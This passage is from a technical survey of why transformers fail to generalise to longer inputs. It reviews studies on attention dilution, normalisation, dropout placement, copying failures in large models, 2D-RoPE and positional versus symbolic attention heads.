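In the *induction* task, the model sees a string of different symbols, then one of them again, and must give the symbol that followed it the first time. For both induction and copying strings made from ten symbols, all the models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged over four seeds. The Forgetting Transformer has the same kind of recency gate as TRA but counts ordinary distance and removes no tokens.

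| Task and length | NoPE | RoPE | Forgetting Transformer | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, 50–100 | 13% | 8% | 15% | 100% |
| Induction, 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Copying, 50–100 | 12% | 4% | 98% | 100% |
| Copying, 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 98% |

The copying result is notable because Han and colleagues proved that a head relying on position alone cannot learn this task for longer inputs. TRA uses content to determine which tokens take part and position to choose among them.

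TRA differs from the Forgetting Transformer in both the threshold and how it counts distance, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributes. Cancelling irrelevant attention weight was not enough by itself. The Differential Transformer, which does this by subtracting one attention pattern from another but keeps RoPE, scored below 5% on both tasks at 50 to 100 tokens.

On a harder test with inputs of up to 500 tokens, TRA was nearly perfect at finding the symbol next to the last occurrence of a trigger, while RoPE scored below 40%. But TRA's bias toward recent tokens made it slightly worse than RoPE at finding the symbol after the first occurrence. In language models of about 100 million parameters trained on 128 tokens at a time, TRA's perplexity kept improving up to 4,096 tokens. The Forgetting Transformer's perplexity also kept improving, though it was consistently a little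 higher, so removing tokens was not essential for text prediction.

Other sparse methods give mixed results. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) found that attention functions that can set weights to exactly zero generalised better than a softmax-like function on synthetic recall and sorting tasks. The softmax-like function's accuracy deteriorated quickly. Giving equal weight to a fixed number of top tokens failed on every task. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures over very large document collections to the same spreading of attention, and tests sharper softmax functions and attention restricted to selected documents.

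### Restoring the signal after attention

Sometimes the correct attention pattern is an even spread, so changing the weights cannot prevent the signal from shrinking. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied such a case, the *set complement task*, in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*. The model sees a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every token missing from it. Every input token matters equally, so a natural solution gives each of the s input tokens an attention weight of 1/s.

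They proved that a one-layer model with such even attention can generalise, but with less precision as inputs grow. Precision here is the gap between the output scores of allowed and forbidden tokens. If the gap is at least C for inputs of one and two tokens, and the model meets a balance condition, the gap is at least 2C/s for inputs of s tokens. With C = 10, an allowed token is at least 22,000 times as probable as a forbidden one after two tokens, but the guaranteed ratio falls to 2.7 after 20 tokens.

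When attention averages more value vectors, each one contributes less to the output. Zsámboki and colleagues proposed normalising the output of each attention block to scale it back up. Many transformers normalise only before the block. The researchers trained 1,000 small models for each length of training input, with a vocabulary of nine tokens. Every variant that normalised after attention could generalise to longer inputs when trained on inputs of three or more tokens. Normalising both before and after attention worked reliably with training inputs as short as two tokens.

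Normalisation after attention also helped on other tasks. When 100 models were trained to find the largest of 5 to 16 items, they reached higher accuracy more reliably with it, and the advantage grew with the number of items. Two-layer RoPE models trained on bracket strings of up to 700 tokens also improved. Of two simpler formal languages, the method helped on only one, with strings of up to 460 tokens after training on up to 100. These comparisons use the checkpoint of each model that did best on validation data that included the longer inputs, so they show what the models can reach rather than what ordinary training would produce.

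Normalisation enlarges everything in the vector by the same factor, so it helps when the output has become too short but still points in the right direction. It cannot separate a target from its competitors. In the set complement task, the model still loses precision even though its attention weights are optimal at every length. Part of the problem, like the shrinking variance of attention outputs on longer inputs, therefore lies in what the network does with those weights.

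## Tests for causes outside the attention weights

When a transformer fails on longer inputs, there is a simple reason to suspect attention first, although the model can also lose precision after attention. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang and colleagues reason by elimination. Apart from attention, a transformer without position encoding (NoPE) consists of an embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, and feed-forward layers. Both process each token separately, so only attention can respond to the number of tokens.

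This argument shows where length enters the computation, but not where the computation fails. A feed-forward layer is trained only on the vectors it receives at short lengths, so it can give a wrong answer if attention passes it different vectors at longer lengths. The argument also doesn't cover models that add position vectors to the tokens. Those vectors may be why Duan and colleagues' windowed addition model fails at ten digits.

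One of Wang and colleagues' experiments hints at such knock-on effects. Sharpening attention more strongly beyond the training length than within it worked no better than sharpening it equally everywhere. They suspect that diffuse attention at early positions produces vectors that make it harder for later tokens to concentrate their attention, but they did not test this.

### A proof with a frozen feed-forward layer

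Huang, Wen and colleagues prove the elimination argument as a theorem in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. Each input gives a starting value for x₀ and a chain of instructions, such as x₁ = g₁(x₀) and x₂ = g₂(x₁). Each g is an action that turns one value into another, and the model writes out the value of each variable in turn. To find x₂, it needs the action g₂ from the instructions and the value of x₁ that it has just written.

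The model has one attention layer, one feed-forward layer and no positional encoding, and it reads each instruction as a single vector. Training has two stages.

1. On one-step chains, attention stays fixed at equal weights. The input contains only the two items the model needs, so the feed-forward layer receives both and learns to apply the actions.
2. On two-step chains, the feed-forward layer stays frozen, and attention learns to pick out the two relevant items.

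The theorem first covers tasks in which exactly one action leads from any value to any other, such as turning a dial a given number of steps. On these tasks, the trained model is almost always right on chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The limit comes from attention dilution. If a share ε of the attention weight goes to irrelevant items on two-step chains, that share is at most about Lε/(1 + Lε) on chains of L steps, ignoring constants. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 9% at 100 steps and 50% at 1,000.

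Attention must find the action and the current value and give them roughly equal weight, because the feed-forward layer learned from an equal mixture of the two. If the action gets much more weight, the model may apply the action to an earlier value instead. The proof shows that the two weights stay balanced on longer chains, which keeps the layer's input similar to its training input.

The guarantee is weaker when the actions are all the permutations of the values. With five values, 24 of the 120 permutations send a given value to a given result. A model that attends to the wrong instruction therefore still has a one in five chance of the right answer, so training does less to concentrate attention on the correct instruction. The proof guarantees success only up to twice the training length.

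Models trained on five-step chains were nearly perfect at 160 steps on a dial-like task with six values, but not on the permutation task. The permutation model caught up after further training on its own answers to chains of 10, 20 and then 40 steps. Attention maps at five steps show one bright line for the action and another for the current value, and both fade at 10 and 20 steps. When Huang, Wen and colleagues shuffled the instructions, attention followed the variable names, so the lookup was by content.

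The attention maps explain the difference between the tasks less neatly than the theorem does. Attention to the correct action weakens at later steps on the permutation task but stays fairly even on the dial task. Attention to the current value, however, is less stable on the dial task. Nobody changed the weights to test whether attention to actions is what matters, so that explanation is a conjecture.

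### Attention outputs that shrink

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, examined what the feed-forward layer receives on longer inputs. They used two tasks, Veličković and colleagues' largest-item task and dictionary lookup. Token order makes no difference in either task, so positional encodings could not be the cause of any failure. The models had one layer and one head, and were trained on inputs of up to 16 items.

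Li and colleagues normalised the attention output by rescaling each vector to a standard spread and then applying a learned scale and shift. They also tried the adaptive temperature described earlier, which sharpens the attention weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Task | Model | 16 items | 1,024 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest item | Baseline | 99.6 | 78.0 | 62.5 | 20.8 |
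| | Normalised output | 99.6 | 81.0 | 66.9 | 22.6 |
| | Adaptive temperature | 99.6 | 81.2 | 69.1 | 27.1 |
| | Both | 99.7 | 84.0 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Dictionary | Baseline | 99.3 | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17.8 |
| | Normalised output | 99.4 | 71.7 | 57.7 | 22.4 |
| | Adaptive temperature | 99.3 | 67.8 | 52.6 | 20.8 |
| | Both | 99.4 | 71.7 | 57.8 | 27.7 |

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit of normalising to the fact that averages of many random items vary less than averages of a few. With equal weights on independent tokens, the standard deviation of each output entry is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens, so going from 16 tokens to 2,048 would shrink it by a factor of about 11. They prove that the variance also goes to zero as N grows with unequal weights, if the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and the value vectors average to zero.

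The effect still appears in real text, which breaks these assumptions. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the standard deviation of one output entry fell roughly as 1/√N with sequence length N on random tokens without positional encoding, and it also fell clearly on ordinary sentences with the encoding. So on longer sequences, a feed-forward layer that learned from widely spread vectors receives vectors closer to their average.

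Whether the fault lies in the attention weights or in what follows them is harder to settle. The shrinking begins with the weights, since a head that puts all its weight on one token passes on that token's value vector at full size, however long the input. In both tasks one item holds the answer, so the correct attention pattern would prevent the problem. The normalisation results show that some of the damage can be repaired after attention. However, the normalised models were trained separately, and on long inputs their weights were also more concentrated, so some of the gain may have come from better attention.

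On the largest-item task at 2,048 items, normalising raised accuracy by 4.4 points, sharpening by 6.6, and the two together by 11.1. The combined gain is almost exactly the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the methods repair different things. On the dictionary task at this length, sharpening alone added nothing, while normalising added about 5 points. The two methods together recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost on the largest-item task. Running the trained baseline with the correct attention weights in place of its own would show how much of the remaining loss is due to attention.

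### Removing the feed-forward layers

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained transformers of up to 18 layers with and without feed-forward layers. One task was to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive, and another was to infer a linear function from examples. Models with only attention layers did about as well as full transformers, and models with only feed-forward layers failed completely.

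Both kinds of working model failed in the same way when a sequence contained an unusually large number. In one attention map, the number 70 received nearly all the weight, and the model based its answer for the whole sequence on it. The model could classify the sign of such numbers correctly when they appeared alone, so the failure was in combining them with the rest of the sequence. The failure occurs even without feed-forward layers.

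This result is about large values, however, and the failure comes from attention concentrating too much, which is the opposite of dilution. With numbers of familiar size, the small models kept working on sequences much longer than the 11 to 40 items they trained on, so the ablation does not explain a failure of length generalisation. The length failures in the study come from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which did not generalise to longer sequences when given five worked examples. Fine-tuning taught the 8B model to handle large numbers but not lengths beyond its training data. Naim and colleagues did not remove the feed-forward layers from these models, and computing limits allowed only a few test batches at each length.

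### Errors that accumulate over the answer

One wrong token can disturb every later step, so errors might accumulate over a long answer. The chain-of-thought experiments of Huang, Wen and colleagues show that this need not ruin long answers. Their models had to continue from their own earlier steps, and a chain counted as correct only if every step was right. For 95% of 160-step chains to be correct, the model could get only about one step in 3,000 wrong. The theorem does not cover accumulated errors, because it applies to steps scored with correct earlier answers supplied.

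Accumulated errors also cannot explain the fading lines in their attention maps. They drew the maps from sampled sequences whose intermediate answers were correct by construction, so the weights weakened with length even without earlier mistakes. In other studies, teacher forcing could show how much of the loss of accuracy comes from accumulated errors, but it would not explain the first mistake.

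### Stopping too soon

Models usually end an answer by writing a special end token. A model may produce the right content but write this token too early. Bhattamishra and colleagues' model with absolute position vectors did this and never went past 12 words. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a recent example, a model trained on four-item sequences that gives a four-item answer to a five-item problem.

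In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated producing the right content from stopping at the right point. They trained some models with end tokens and others without. At test time they blocked the end token and cut each answer at the correct length. The table gives the median exact-match accuracy, in per cent, over five runs for transformers with sinusoidal positional encodings on SCAN, the task of turning commands into actions.

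| Longest training answer | End token, stops by itself | End token, correct length supplied | No end token, correct length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| 26 | 0 | 76 | 82 |
| 30 | 9 | 78 | 89 |
| 36 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 0 | 97 | 100 |

In the last two rows, a model that seemed unable to produce longer answers got almost all of them right once it no longer had to decide when to stop. The scores at 22 actions are lower because about 80% of the test commands use a template that does not appear in the training data.

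Training without the end token usually improved the content too. Newman and colleagues suggest that a model that must predict the end learns to track its absolute position in the answer, and that this tracking fails beyond the training length. Their evidence comes from the internal states of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and they did not inspect attention in the transformers. Correct content suggests that the transformers still found the tokens they needed, but the decision to stop could also depend on attention, for example to check whether any of the command remains.

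Errors in deciding when to stop explained much less of the failure on longer sequences in translation. For transformers trained on German sentences with English translations of up to 25 words, choosing the best stopping point on longer sentences raised the BLEU score from 13.3 to 17.1, compared with about 29 at training lengths. Leaving the end token out of training made no consistent difference.

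### Regularisation during training

Hu and colleagues' NoPE model got worse on long texts as training continued, which resembles ordinary overfitting. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter transformers on 2,000-token texts. With weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, accuracy on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, accuracy peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55% higher, but accuracy had fallen by almost half by the end of training.

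Dropout, which sets random entries of a vector to zero during training, delayed the decline much more effectively when applied after normalisation than before it, the usual order in transformers. In the usual order, normalisation shrinks the vector to offset the noise that dropout adds, so the next layer receives smaller average inputs in training than in use. If dropout removes 30% of the entries and the part it acts on makes up half the vector's squared size, the average is about 9% smaller. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this shift in the average. Vasylenko and colleagues also designed a variant, VPAD, that largely preserves the variance as well.

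They tested these versions on SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, starting from a checkpoint trained on 4,000-token texts. In the layers with RoPE, they let each token attend only to the last 4,000 tokens. They then trained the model on another billion tokens, again in 4,000-token texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent at finding one fact and on RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks.

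| Further training | One fact, 4K | 8K | 256K | RULER, 4K | 8K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 100 | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

All four versions have the same architecture and positional encoding, so neither can explain the differences. The limited window also kept the distances RoPE had to encode within the range seen in training, yet the version with weight decay still failed at 8,000 tokens. The gains came with some loss of accuracy at the training length. They also qualify Zhou and colleagues' finding that dropout severely harmed addition of longer numbers. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute that harm to dropout's usual placement.

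Vasylenko and colleagues mainly measure the inputs to the linear layers, not attention weights. Some of those layers produce the queries and keys, so dropout may well work by making attention more robust. Scaling the attention logits with length added a separate gain, raising the VPAD model's score from 68.0 to 76.2 on a task of learning from many examples in 512,000 tokens of text. They conclude that dropout and scaling address different problems, but both could act on attention, with dropout improving which tokens rank highest and scaling improving how much weight those tokens get.

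Mamba2, a recurrent model without softmax attention, provides better evidence for a cause beyond attention weights. Properly placed dropout raised its accuracy at finding one fact in 16,000 tokens from 0% to 100%. Models can therefore overfit to the training length without softmax dilution, though this does not show that transformers overfit in the same way.

### Supervising the intermediate states

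Length generalisation might also fail because the model's internal record of its progress becomes less accurate as a computation gets longer. Gokul and Meher (2026) tested this in *ORION* by training models to make the correct intermediate state readable from their internal vectors after every step. One task is to find which cells a hole passes through after a sheet of paper is folded several times. The other, GridShift, is to track labels while rows and columns of a grid rotate. The models were trained on up to four operations and tested on five to eight, or on a larger sheet or grid. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent.

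| Model | Folding, more operations | Folding, larger sheet | GridShift, more operations | GridShift, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 2.1 | 17.1 | 9.3 | 31.4 |
| RoPE | 65.1 | 19.1 | 57.5 | 30.9 |
| Absolute positions, supervised states | 2.6 | 17.1 | 6.3 | 30.6 |
| RoPE, supervised states | 66.7 | 19.6 | 59.8 | 30.8 |

These figures show that nearly all of the recovery on longer computations came from RoPE, although the abstract attributes it to supervision. Supervision alone had no useful effect, and adding it to RoPE gained only about two points. Supervision helped more in a separate comparison with a 26-million-parameter model, where it raised accuracy on longer folding programs from 54.6% to 62.8%.

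Gokul and Meher measured how far the internal vectors moved at each step, relative to their normal spread, but did not report attention weights. In models with absolute positions, supervision cut this movement from 1.18 to 0.45, yet the models still failed on longer programs. Models with RoPE alone had the largest movement, 1.36, but succeeded on most of the longer programs. This movement therefore cannot be the main reason for the failures.

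RoPE's advantage may have come through attention, but switching to it also removed the absolute position vectors from the values and the feed-forward inputs, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. None of the four models worked on larger sheets or grids. Gokul and Meher suggest that these larger inputs contain tokens whose vectors training never adjusted. If so, even perfect attention would retrieve information that the rest of the network had not learned to use.

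## Evidence from trained language models

Copying a string is close to a pure test of attention. Every token of the answer is already in the input, so the rest of the network only has to pass it on and decide when to stop. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, set this task for five large language models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. All five failed on a substantial share of the strings. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied bracket strings.)

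### Exact copying in large models

The strings used only two symbols and were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, with 50 strings in each of five length ranges. The researchers chose symbols that are single tokens for each model, so even the longest string and its copy came to about 8,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once). Some strings were 95% a's and 5% b's. Others had a nested structure, built by writing the string so far, one random symbol, and the string so far again, so that 0 might grow into 010 and then 0100010. In a more practical test, models had to rewrite 200 to 500 simulated measurements, taken from signals that repeated every 2 to 10 values, as a Python list.

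Every model became less accurate on longer inputs, and scores often fell well below 50%. That decline alone is weak evidence that the models learned a faulty rule, because only exact copies counted as correct and longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the length at 1,000 symbols. Wen and colleagues repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols until it filled the string, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. With ten-symbol blocks, flipping 2% of symbols leaves about 82% of the blocks intact, and flipping 10% leaves about 35%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied more accurately when fewer blocks survived, so adding random errors made the repetitive strings easier to copy.

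Wen and colleagues ran these tests in June 2026, so the results do not cover models released since. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini. *Copying Under Repetition* (October 2026) reports the same weakness in frontier models that copy random strings accurately. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. The model failed to stop at the right length, and attending to the wrong input symbol would not explain this, since every symbol was a b.

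### Matching text instead of tracking position

Wen and colleagues describe two ways a model can copy a sequence. It can track its position and copy the token at the same position in the source. Or it can search the source for the last few tokens it wrote and copy the token that follows them, which is what *induction heads* do. This second method works well when every run of tokens is unique, but it is ambiguous in 0110111, where 011 is followed once by 0 and once by 1.

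They conjecture that language models mix the two methods. The positional method would fail on longer strings and the matching method on repetitive ones, which are the two weaknesses they observed.

Small models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when one symbol dominated. A likely reason is that parts of an unbalanced string match by chance more often. Two separate 13-symbol stretches match about once in 8,192 cases if the symbols are equally likely, but 27% of the time if one symbol makes up 95% of the string. Training on unbalanced strings largely fixed the problem at training lengths, but no model generalised reliably to longer strings, whether it used RoPE, ALiBi, no positional encoding (NoPE) or RoPE in only some layers (RNoPE). Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on unbalanced strings did not fix its copying errors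 either.

Han and colleagues' proof that relative heads fail on growing offsets covers heads that use position alone. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols, even if it also uses content. But they also construct a two-layer RoPE model that copies strings up to a length that grows almost with the square of the size of its weights. Large models have many more layers, so their architecture does not rule out copying by position, but training leads them to a different solution.

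### Attention inside and beyond the training length

Wen and colleagues drew heat maps to see what a two-layer RoPE model had learned from training on strings of up to 100 symbols. The model had two heads in the first layer and one in the second.

One attention map shows a failed copy of a 100-symbol string, a length within the training range. The first layer has stripes, where many tokens attend to the markers around the source string. The model could use these markers to work out how far along it is. The layer also has diagonal lines, which the researchers interpret as matching of nearby text. The head in the second layer should link each copied symbol to its source. It attends to the right tokens, but at regular intervals it also gives large weights to wrong tokens nearby.

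When the string is longer than those in training, the stripes become patchy once the copy passes the training range, and then stop. The diagonals remain, and the second layer again attends to the wrong neighbours. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model has lost its positional signal and has only a matching method that repeated text can mislead.

These maps have the same limits as Duan and colleagues' original maps, because they show single failures of one small model and nobody corrected the attention weights to see whether the model then copied correctly. Copying by position and copying by matching can also produce the same diagonal, since the source is the same distance back for every symbol within a string. The repetition experiment is better evidence, because a model that copied purely by position would handle repetitive and random strings equally well.

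### Turning a growing offset into a fixed one

Wen and colleagues' remedy is a new positional encoding, *2D-RoPE*, which treats text as a grid and gives each token a row number and a column number. A line break ends the row and resets the column to zero. Half of each query and key rotates according to the row, and the other half according to the column. For the string 011, the grid looks like this:

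| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | Input | : | 0 | 1 | 1 | line break |
| **Row 1** | Output | : | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

To write the first symbol of the copy, the model starts from the colon in row 1, column 1, and must read the symbol in row 0, column 2. For the next symbol, it starts from row 1, column 2, and must read row 0, column 3. The source symbol is always one row up and one column to the right, whatever the length of the string. With ordinary positions, the source symbol is n + 2 places back for a string of n symbols, which is 5 places here and 102 for a string of 100 symbols.

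After training on strings of up to 100 symbols, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at 1,000 times that length, and 12-layer models did so at up to 100 times. Wen and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model of this kind can copy very long strings using position alone. Their construction puts more than half of the attention weight on the source symbol. This is enough because 0 and 1 have opposite value vectors, so the remaining weight cannot change which symbol is copied.

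They then pretrained language models on web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, changing only the encoding, and fine-tuned them to copy unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table gives exact-copy accuracy in per cent.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 7 billion | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
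| 730 million | 15 billion | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 730 million | 100 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0 | 0 |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 100 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | | 2D-RoPE | 100 | 100 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The advantage is large but falls far short of the thousandfold result in small models. It also depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. At three different rates, the largest 2D-RoPE model scored 15%, 62% and 99% on 8,000-symbol strings. The paper reports two conflicting sets of scores for the nested strings, which were not part of the fine-tuning. At 8,000 symbols, the largest 2D-RoPE model scores 87% in one set and 2% in the other, although 2D-RoPE is ahead of RoPE in both. The new encoding did little harm elsewhere. On common-sense questions, it was one point behind RoPE in the smallest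 model and about one point ahead in the largest.

2D-RoPE needs a line break between the source and the copy, and it lost most of its advantage when Wen and colleagues used an asterisk instead. Auto-2D-RoPE, a variant that learns the rows and columns from the text, still generalised. Copying a passage of several lines would also bring back an offset that grows with the passage, because each line's source would be as many rows above it as the passage has lines.

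These results support both explanations of length generalisation. The pretrained models differed only in their encoding, which determined whether they could copy strings of 4,000 symbols. But 2D-RoPE, like RoPE, affects the calculation only through the attention logits, and its purpose is to make the correct attention pattern easy to learn. The two-layer proof shows that ordinary RoPE also allows a correct pattern, which fits the view that the encoding matters because it affects which pattern the model learns.

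Like Position Coupling for addition, 2D-RoPE supplies part of the solution, because its grid lines up each symbol with its source. The grid would not line them up for reversing a string, where the needed column changes at every step.

### Positional and symbolic heads

Copying by position and copying by matching correspond to two kinds of attention head. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* separates them with the shuffling test described earlier. Suppose a head gives the tokens red, blue and green the logits 1, 5 and 2, and the tokens are then reordered to blue, red, green. A positional head still gives 1, 5 and 2 in that order, so red now has the largest logit. A symbolic head gives 5, 1 and 2, so blue still has the largest. The paper proves that a head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same logit.

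By this definition, every head in a NoPE model is symbolic, because its logits contain no positional term. These heads can still use position if earlier layers have added positional information to the token vectors.

Few attention heads in real models are purely positional or purely symbolic, so the researchers scored them by swapping blocks of the input and checking whether the attention weights stayed in place (positional) or moved with the blocks (symbolic). They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a list of 256 people and their favourite colours. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and those in later layers were more symbolic. Symbolic behaviour was associated with RoPE's slow rotations and positional behaviour with faster ones.

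In a test on small one-head models, those restricted to slow rotations did badly at fetching the token at a given position, and those restricted to fast rotations did badly at finding a token by its label. The rotation speeds in the encoding therefore limit which kind of head a model can learn.

### Jumping by number and by letter

Urrutia and colleagues used the same scores to study the number and letter puzzles described earlier. They trained a much smaller version of the language model GPT-J, with 12 layers and one head per layer, from scratch on 17-token puzzles that needed one to four jumps. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads, while the number puzzle needed positional heads to make the jumps and then symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers.

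The researchers then made the puzzles longer by adding tokens that the model did not need. Accuracy on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% at lengths up to 850 tokens, but the model hardly generalised to longer number puzzles.

They attribute the difference to the gap between the largest and second-largest logits in an idealised head with one rotation speed. For the number puzzle, this gap is at most 2π²/n² with n tokens, because some rotation angles must nearly coincide when there are many positions. The limit is 0.07 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. For the letter puzzle with eight letters and no rotation, the gap can stay at 0.29 however long the input is. The formula is only a rough guide to trained models, which use many speeds. For the slow rotation that dominated one layer of the letter model, it gives a gap of zero at about 290 tokens, but the model was still accurate at that length.

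Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-jump versions of the puzzles to three commercial models with reasoning turned off. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Length | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87 | 98 | 56 | 95 | 34 | 89 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
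| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |
| 300 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

The researchers kept only models that scored at least 85% on the 16-token letter puzzle, so the selection favoured that puzzle. Two of the three models were already poor at the 16-token number puzzle, so only GPT-5.4 shows a clear fall from good performance. Longer lists also allow longer jumps, which makes the number puzzle harder in itself. The letter scores fell too, so content matching weakens on long inputs even when only one token matches.

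### Training on images

Changing the training data can also move a model from positional to symbolic methods. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio et al., 2026) trained a 12-layer RoPE model on a two-step lookup. The input might describe a red circle and a green triangle, then state that the triangle is item 2 and the circle is item 1. Asked about red, the model must answer item 1. After training on text with up to eight objects, the model had perfect accuracy at those sizes but averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

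Training then continued with pictures in place of the written descriptions before returning to text. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although no training example had more than eight objects.

Buzeta and colleagues tested how the model linked colours to items by applying a form of activation patching to pairs of inputs on which a positional method and a symbolic, content-based one would give different answers. The final layer relied almost entirely on position before image training and mainly on content afterwards. They suggest that images discourage the positional method because a shape can appear anywhere in an image.

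Attention knockout showed which connections each version used. In the text-only model, accuracy depended on the link from the colour in the question to the same colour in the description, and on the link from each shape in the item list to the same shape in the description. Blocking attention between a colour and its own shape had little effect. The model seems to have matched colours to shapes by their position in the description. For example, if red and the circle are both in the first pair, the answer is the circle's item. In the image-trained models, the link from a shape to its colour became essential, because these models attached the colour to the shape. Some runs then used the colour to find the item, and others used the shape.

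Both versions found tokens in the description by matching content, but attention passed on a place number in one and a colour or shape in the other. "Positional" therefore has a slightly different meaning here than in the shuffling test. The model used RoPE throughout, so a change of encoding cannot explain the gain.

Pictures take up many tokens, so image training exposed the model to larger position numbers, which may explain part of its improvement on longer lists. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted 100 tokens that the model could not attend to between the pairs in the text. This padding raised the text-only model's accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, and they credit images with the remaining gain. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of images, because the image-trained models started from a model already trained with this padding and also practised a simpler matching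 task. Adding padding again after image training raised accuracy to 83.6%.

Released models show a similar difference. On a text-only lookup task, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and the text model Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%. The ratio of symbolic to positional influence was 2.46 in the vision version and 1.82 in the text version. The vision and text versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 differed in the same direction, but by less. The vision and text versions may also differ in ways other than exposure to images.

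### When content is enough

A model that finds tokens by content can generalise to longer inputs without any position signal if the query matches only one token, or if all the matching tokens would give the same answer. The letter puzzle meets this condition.

Matching tokens by content fails when the rule refers to position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* proves that a one-layer model with a symbolic head, which attends by content, cannot fetch the token at a requested position, because swapping two earlier tokens changes the right answer but not the head's output. Under some restrictions on the model, a positional head also cannot look up a token by its label.

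Some tasks need both content and position. If a name appears twice with different numbers and the model must return the latest, matching the name leaves two candidate tokens, and the model needs position to choose between them. The same paper proves that one RoPE head can do this with two rotation speeds, one of them zero. With the zero speed, content matching does not depend on distance, and the other speed favours the more recent match. In experiments, a head with only one speed could not learn the task.

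Copying a repetitive string is harder because the attention head has to pick the match at the corresponding position, not the first or latest one. 2D-RoPE helps by giving that position a fixed offset.
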